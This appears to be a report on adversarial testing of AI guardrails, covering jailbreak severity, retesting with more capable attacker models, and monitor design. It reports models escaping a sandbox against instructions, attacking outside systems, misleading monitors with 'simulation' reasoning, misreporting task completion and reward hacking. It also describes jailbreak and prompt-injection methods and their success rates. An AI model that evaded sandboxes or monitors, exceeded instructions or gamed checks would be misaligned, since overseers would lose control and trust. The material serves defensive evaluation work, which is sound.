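- How little effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find or obtain it?

The sum of the scores determines a provisional level. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, it is CJS-0 regardless of the other answers. Assessors can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the developer has no foreseeable fix, for example because the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model.

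A jailbreak's severity level can fall without any change to the guardrail. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

This makes the scale useful for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first. But as with Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5, low severity isn't evidence that the patches generalise, so developers should report the number of breaks and their severity separately.

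### Does full access overstate the threat?

A guardrail should be tested against attackers with full access to it, even though most attackers will never see a company's classifier or a private verifier's code. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. A defence that withstands an attacker with full access will also withstand one with less, but the reverse isn't true.

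The principle allows some secrets, but Carlini and colleagues say that a defender should be able to replace them easily if they leak, and that attackers shouldn't be able to work them out by querying the system. Test inputs that a verifier generates afresh for each run meet both conditions. The verifier's code is a poorer secret, because rewriting it takes work and an agent that learns whether it passed can gradually infer what the code checks. A classifier has similar problems, since retraining it is slow and every blocked request reveals something about its threshold.

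Attackers can also develop attacks on a substitute model. Ehghaghi and colleagues did this with full access to an open model, then used the attacks on a different model, treating its internals as hidden. The attacks succeeded 15% of the time. Attacks with direct access to models of similar size usually did much better, so hiding the internals gave real but incomplete protection.

The objection is right that the blind rate better predicts how often an agent that sees only the task would cheat. The full-access rate shows how much protection would remain if the code leaked, so a developer who publishes only the blind rate should explain why the code will stay secret for as long as the guardrail is in use.

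## What changes when the next model is more capable, and what should be tested again?

The result of even a good adaptive test applies only to the attacker and target tested. A new model may be able to carry out attacks that the old one couldn't, or continue an attack for longer. Its reasoning may mislead the monitor, and its ordinary behaviour may have changed so much that the old thresholds no longer fit. Results from older models are a poor guide to how much these changes will matter, so the developer should attack the guardrail again with the new model.

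### New actions come within reach

A patch can fail because the new model finds an exploit that the old one never produced. Claude Opus 5 did this on KernelBench when it moved work to a processor that the clock didn't measure.

A more capable model can also make an old exploit more dangerous. Jailbreaks often make a chatbot worse at the task the attacker wants done, which limits the harm. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss for 28 jailbreaks on five benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest thinking setting. The attack success rate could therefore stay at 1% from one model to the next while each successful attack became more useful to the attacker.

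### The model keeps trying

Persistence alone can defeat a guardrail. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% in ten attempts, 10% in a hundred and 63% in a thousand. A model can therefore be more likely to succeed because it makes more attempts, even if it is no more skilful.

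Real attempts don't fit this formula exactly, partly because some targets are harder than others. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which models repeated jailbreak attempts, finds that the hardest prompts determine how the success rate behaves over many attempts. Suppose p is 0.2% on half the tasks and zero on the rest. The average is still 0.1%, but a thousand attempts per task would break only 43% of the tasks. But Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker that could see its earlier attempts did better than one making the same number of independent attempts, especially when the number was large.

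OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, and OpenAI allowed limited internal use under monitoring. In one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to an internal channel, but the model followed the benchmark's instructions to post them publicly. Its sandbox should have prevented this. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox and found one.

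OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed this kind of behaviour. They were designed for models that worked for shorter periods, and a short test is unlikely to reveal a weakness that takes many attempts to find. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of finding the weakness (p = 0.1%), a test that allows ten attempts would miss it 99% of the time.

OpenAI paused access to the model and used the incidents to write new evaluations. It also trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks. Many existing controls checked one action at a time, but a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.

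### What replaying known incidents can show

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

The replay is good evidence that the safeguards would now catch most repeats of these incidents, but much weaker evidence that they would catch new ones, because OpenAI designed them with these incidents in mind. The number of replayed incidents also matters. If a monitor caught all ten incidents in a set of ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, even for incidents of the same kind.

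OpenAI points out that a replay may not reproduce the misbehaviour, since the model's behaviour is partly random and the reconstructed environment is imperfect. A run where the model behaves well doesn't test the monitor, so developers should count only the runs where the misbehaviour recurs. They can instead give the monitor the stored record of the original incident, but then they can't see how the model would respond to being blocked.

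Replaying an old incident with a new model has further problems. Anthropic did this after several Claude models attacked real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. It gave newer models the record up to just before a harmful step and let them take one turn. Claude Opus 5 declined to proceed every time it was given Claude Mythos 5's record.

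Anthropic then ran simulated versions of the scenario from the beginning. Opus 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 31% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. These runs lasted many turns, and an automated tester tried to provoke misbehaviour, so the 31% isn't directly comparable with the perfect result in the replay. But Anthropic warns against relying on one-turn replays, in which the new model continues from another model's actions.

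Claude Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in the comparison, took severely harmful actions in 33% of the simulated runs, far less often than Mythos 5. A more capable model isn't always more likely to attempt harmful actions, so the retest should measure how often the model attempts them separately from how well it can carry them out.

### When the model's reasoning misleads the monitor

Many monitors are language models, so if the next model is more capable, a weaker model can end up monitoring a stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies games between an overseer and a model trying to get past it, and finds that the overseer is less likely to win as the gap in ability widens.

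When Anthropic checked whether its existing tools would have caught the incidents, one monitor, based on Claude Opus 4.8, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly reasoned that its environment was a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the actions as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the user's messages, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

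Removing the reasoning wouldn't always help, though. In another incident with an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5, the monitor flagged the activity only because the model's reasoning identified the harm. A developer could run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate if either run raises a flag. That would probably produce more false alarms, so the developer would also need to check the benign pass rate.

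A more capable monitor may not help either. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models as monitors on a task that a 20-line program could do as well as theoretically possible. The models fell 30 to 49 percentage points short of that level, and the size of the shortfall had no detectable relationship to their general capability, although a sample of nine models could reveal only a large effect. When told what to compare, the models scored 99.7% and 100% in two tests. Developers should therefore try giving a failing monitor clearer instructions before assuming they need a more capable one.

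### When old thresholds no longer fit

A new model can make a guardrail fail without any attack, as Shire and Kim showed when they replaced the language model behind a set of frozen probes. The same can happen to monitors that watch an agent's behaviour.

*CURA* (2026) compares two agents that operate a computer. The stronger one solved 290 of 361 tasks and the weaker one 113. When the stronger agent reported that it had finished a task, it was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 44.9% for the weaker agent. The weaker agent reported failure 142 times, while the stronger one never did, despite failing 71 tasks. A monitor that relied on these failure reports would therefore have caught none of the stronger agent's failures. The weaker agent also took 2.8 times as many steps, so an alarm for unusually long sessions would need a different threshold for each agent.

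Detection rates can vary just as widely between models of similar ability. Anthropic tested the classifier that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product on three of the incidents. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. The incidents differed, and Anthropic suggests the research model's looked more like an ordinary security exercise, which the classifier is instructed to allow. Even so, a developer who had tested the classifier only on Mythos 5 would have greatly overestimated its protection against a similarly capable model.

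### Old exploits that still work

An old attack sometimes still works on a more capable model, even though capability jumps draw attention to new ones. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model whose weights (the numbers that define it) anyone can download. It refused every harmful request they made directly, but a jailbreak posted on social media for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged with a 100% success rate. This took about 15 minutes of effort.

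It isn't clear whether DeepSeek ever patched V3.2 against this jailbreak, so there may have been no patch for the new model to lose. Either way, replaying known public jailbreaks before release would have revealed the problem. This test matters even more for a model with published weights, because the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

### How success varies with the capability gap

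*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a developer could predict the next attacker's success from its general ability, using more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. The researchers removed the attackers' safety training so that refusals wouldn't distort the results, then used four automated jailbreak methods and kept the highest success rate for each pair.

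They measured ability by the share of questions a model answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test. They transformed each score x into logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), which spreads out scores close to 0 or 1. The capability gap is then

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score),

and their median curve across targets is

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

The curve gives these predictions for a few example scores:

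| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 62% | 31% |
| 62% | 80% | 9% |
| 80% | 80% | 31% |
| 88% | 80% | 56% |

If only the target model improves, attacks succeed much less often. But once attackers have an equally capable model, the predicted success rate returns to 31%, and a stronger one raises it further. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model, even if the systems haven't changed.

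The curve is too rough to replace testing. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, probably because of their safety training. Attackers' success also correlated more strongly with their scores in social sciences, such as psychology, than with their scores in science and mathematics, so an overall score may not reflect the skills that matter most.

Training a model specifically to attack others can also make it a much stronger attacker than its general ability suggests. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later updates, reports that specially trained attackers with only a billion parameters can jailbreak much larger models. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their curve might not capture such attackers, but note that attackers trained on one target often do poorly against newer targets.

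Later experiments support the general finding that capable models make good attackers. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) let four reasoning models attack nine others with no human help after the initial instructions. They report an overall success rate of 97.14%, which equals 68 of their 70 harmful requests. This rate probably counts a request as successful if any attacker succeeded with it against any target. If so, a typical pair of attacker and target had a lower success rate.

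### Why the new model should be the attacker

The best evidence against extrapolating comes from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026), which used four Gemini models both as attackers and as targets. Each attacker ran as 16 cooperating agents, which tried to get the target to make an unrelated tool call in each of 100 scenarios. The table gives the share of scenarios in which they succeeded within 150 queries.

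| Target | 3.6 Flash attacking | 3.7 Flash attacking | 3.8 Flash attacking | 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

The three older models never succeeded against Argon, so a developer who tested only with them would have had no trend to extrapolate. When Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios, and in 34% when the query limit rose from 150 to 320. The older models' results against the other three targets would also have been misleading. They did about equally well as one another against each one, but Argon more than doubled the success rate against two of those targets.

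These results partly fit the idea of a capability gap, since the older attackers all failed against the stronger target. But when models attacked themselves, with no gap, success rates ranged from 13% to 83%, so the targets' defences had evidently changed as well as their general ability. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the safeguards outside the models and used mostly harmless tool calls as goals, so the figures don't show how often a real attack on Gemini would succeed.

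The same experiment shows why replaying old exploits can't replace searching for new ones. Kurakin and colleagues gave some attackers a collection of strategies that had worked against an older Gemini model. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target, the collection raised the success rate from 9% to 27% when the same model was the attacker, but only from 65% to 66% when Argon was. When Argon started with no strategies but could save the ones it discovered for later scenarios, its success rate reached 95%. A retest should therefore let the new model build on its own discoveries.

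Developers already use this approach to test containment. Anthropic has used its own models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes since it developed Claude Mythos Preview. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI had its strongest models attack the boundaries around its training systems in 2026. An early version of a model may be less capable than the finished one, so the developer should repeat the most important tests just before release.

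### A retest with invented numbers

Suppose a developer wants to replace the chatbot behind a jailbreak classifier and has an unrestricted early version of the new model to use as an attacker. Before testing, the developer writes down three results that would stop the release: any previously blocked exploit works again, exploits from new families succeed in more than 1% of attempts, or fewer than 97% of benign requests get through.

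The developer first replays 200 stored jailbreaks on the old and new chatbots, with the same classifier and settings. None works on the old chatbot, but four work on the new one, which can decode disguised requests that the old one garbled. Those four are enough to stop the release, but the developer keeps testing so that it can fix all the problems it finds at once.

It then runs fresh attacks, giving each attacker the same access, the same feedback and 1,000 attempts at each chatbot.

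| Attacker | ASR, old chatbot | ASR, new chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| New model | 12.0% | 5.0% |

Testing with only the old attacker would make the new chatbot look five times as safe as the old one. But the new attacker succeeds against the new chatbot 25 times as often as the old attacker does, and even more often against the old chatbot, which people are still using. Testing both attackers against both chatbots also separates the effect of a new target from that of a new attacker, which *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* couldn't do for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

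Comparing attackers over an equal number of attempts is fair only if each attempt uses about the same computing power. If the new model uses ten times as much per attempt, the developer should also compare the attackers at equal total computing power. A longer run with the new model is also worth adding because, by design, the equal limits exclude the effect of persistence.

The next step is to sort the new attacker's 50 successes against the new chatbot. Twenty belong to known families and 30 to three new ones. The new families therefore account for 60% of successes, and they succeed in 3% of all attempts, which is above the 1% limit. The developer needs both figures because the share of successes from new families can rise even when the guardrail gets stronger. If the patches had stopped every known exploit, that share would have been 100%.

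The retest also needs to count new families of exploits. In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), more searching raised the number of successful attacks on an AI agent from 10 to 54, but all of them belonged to the same four types. A Good–Turing estimate from the old model's exploits wouldn't have predicted the three new families.

The developer then checks 2,000 legitimate requests. The benign pass rate was 98% with the old chatbot but is 94% with the new one, because its longer, more detailed answers cross the classifier's threshold more often. Raising the threshold would fix this, but the developer would then have to repeat the attacks.

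After patching the classifier and adjusting its threshold, the developer reruns every test with fresh attacks. No old exploit works, the benign pass rate is 97.5%, and the new model succeeds in one of 1,000 attempts. The 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 0.5%, so the guardrail passes.

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes a thousand attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer therefore releases the model to its own staff first, then to a small group of outside users, and suspends any account after ten blocked attempts. The suspension rule keeps the chance of success to about 1% per account, or about 5% if the true rate is at the upper limit. An attacker could open more accounts, so the developer also looks for similar attempts across accounts. If anyone finds a working exploit from a new family, the developer goes back to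 the previous stage until it has patched the weakness and repeated the tests.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a similar progression, from sandboxed research to closely monitored internal use to public release, with different safeguards at each stage. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports this approach, because limited use revealed behaviour that earlier tests had missed.

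Developers sometimes hold a model back. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Writing down the exact bar before testing makes it harder to lower once the results are in.

### When the monitor affects training

A monitor needs extra care if its flags affect the model's reward. Suppose training penalises every flagged run, and the share of runs flagged falls from 10% to 1%. The model may have stopped cheating, or it may have learned to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and it's impossible to tell which from the monitor's figures alone.

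A developer can check whether a model has learned to avoid a monitor by keeping a second monitor that works differently and has no effect on the reward, and by having people review a sample of runs that neither monitor flags. If the share of runs flagged by the first monitor falls to 1% while the share flagged by the second stays near 10%, the model has probably learned to avoid the first. The developer should also not use the second monitor to decide which version of the model to train further, because repeatedly choosing versions with low scores can have a similar effect to training on those scores.

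When Anthropic adapted a classifier for sandbox escapes to its training environments, it modified the classifier so that training wouldn't give the model an incentive to evade it. Anthropic had also found that some training runs accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's private reasoning. It tries to avoid this because a model could learn to hide its real reasons, which would make any monitor that reads its reasoning less useful.

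Anthropic's monitoring also had trouble keeping up with the amount of training. The company began building tools to detect unwanted behaviour during training at the time of Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose reward hacking it had noticed only late. The tools grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment. But a person still had to rule on each flagged environment, and staff had fallen behind by the time of the April freeze. A retest therefore has to measure the speed of the whole process as well as the monitor's accuracy. If a new model triggers 300 flags a day and staff can review 100, the backlog grows by 200 a day even if every flag is correct.

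Fixing the environment may also come too late if the model has already learned to cheat. When Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to an imaginary reviewer in February 2026, the habit had already spread to tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Repairing the original environments would have stopped rewarding the habit but might not have removed it, so Anthropic went back to a version of the model saved before the behaviour appeared and lost three days of training. Other developers can do the same only if they save versions often enough and notice the problem before the last clean version is too old to be worth returning to.
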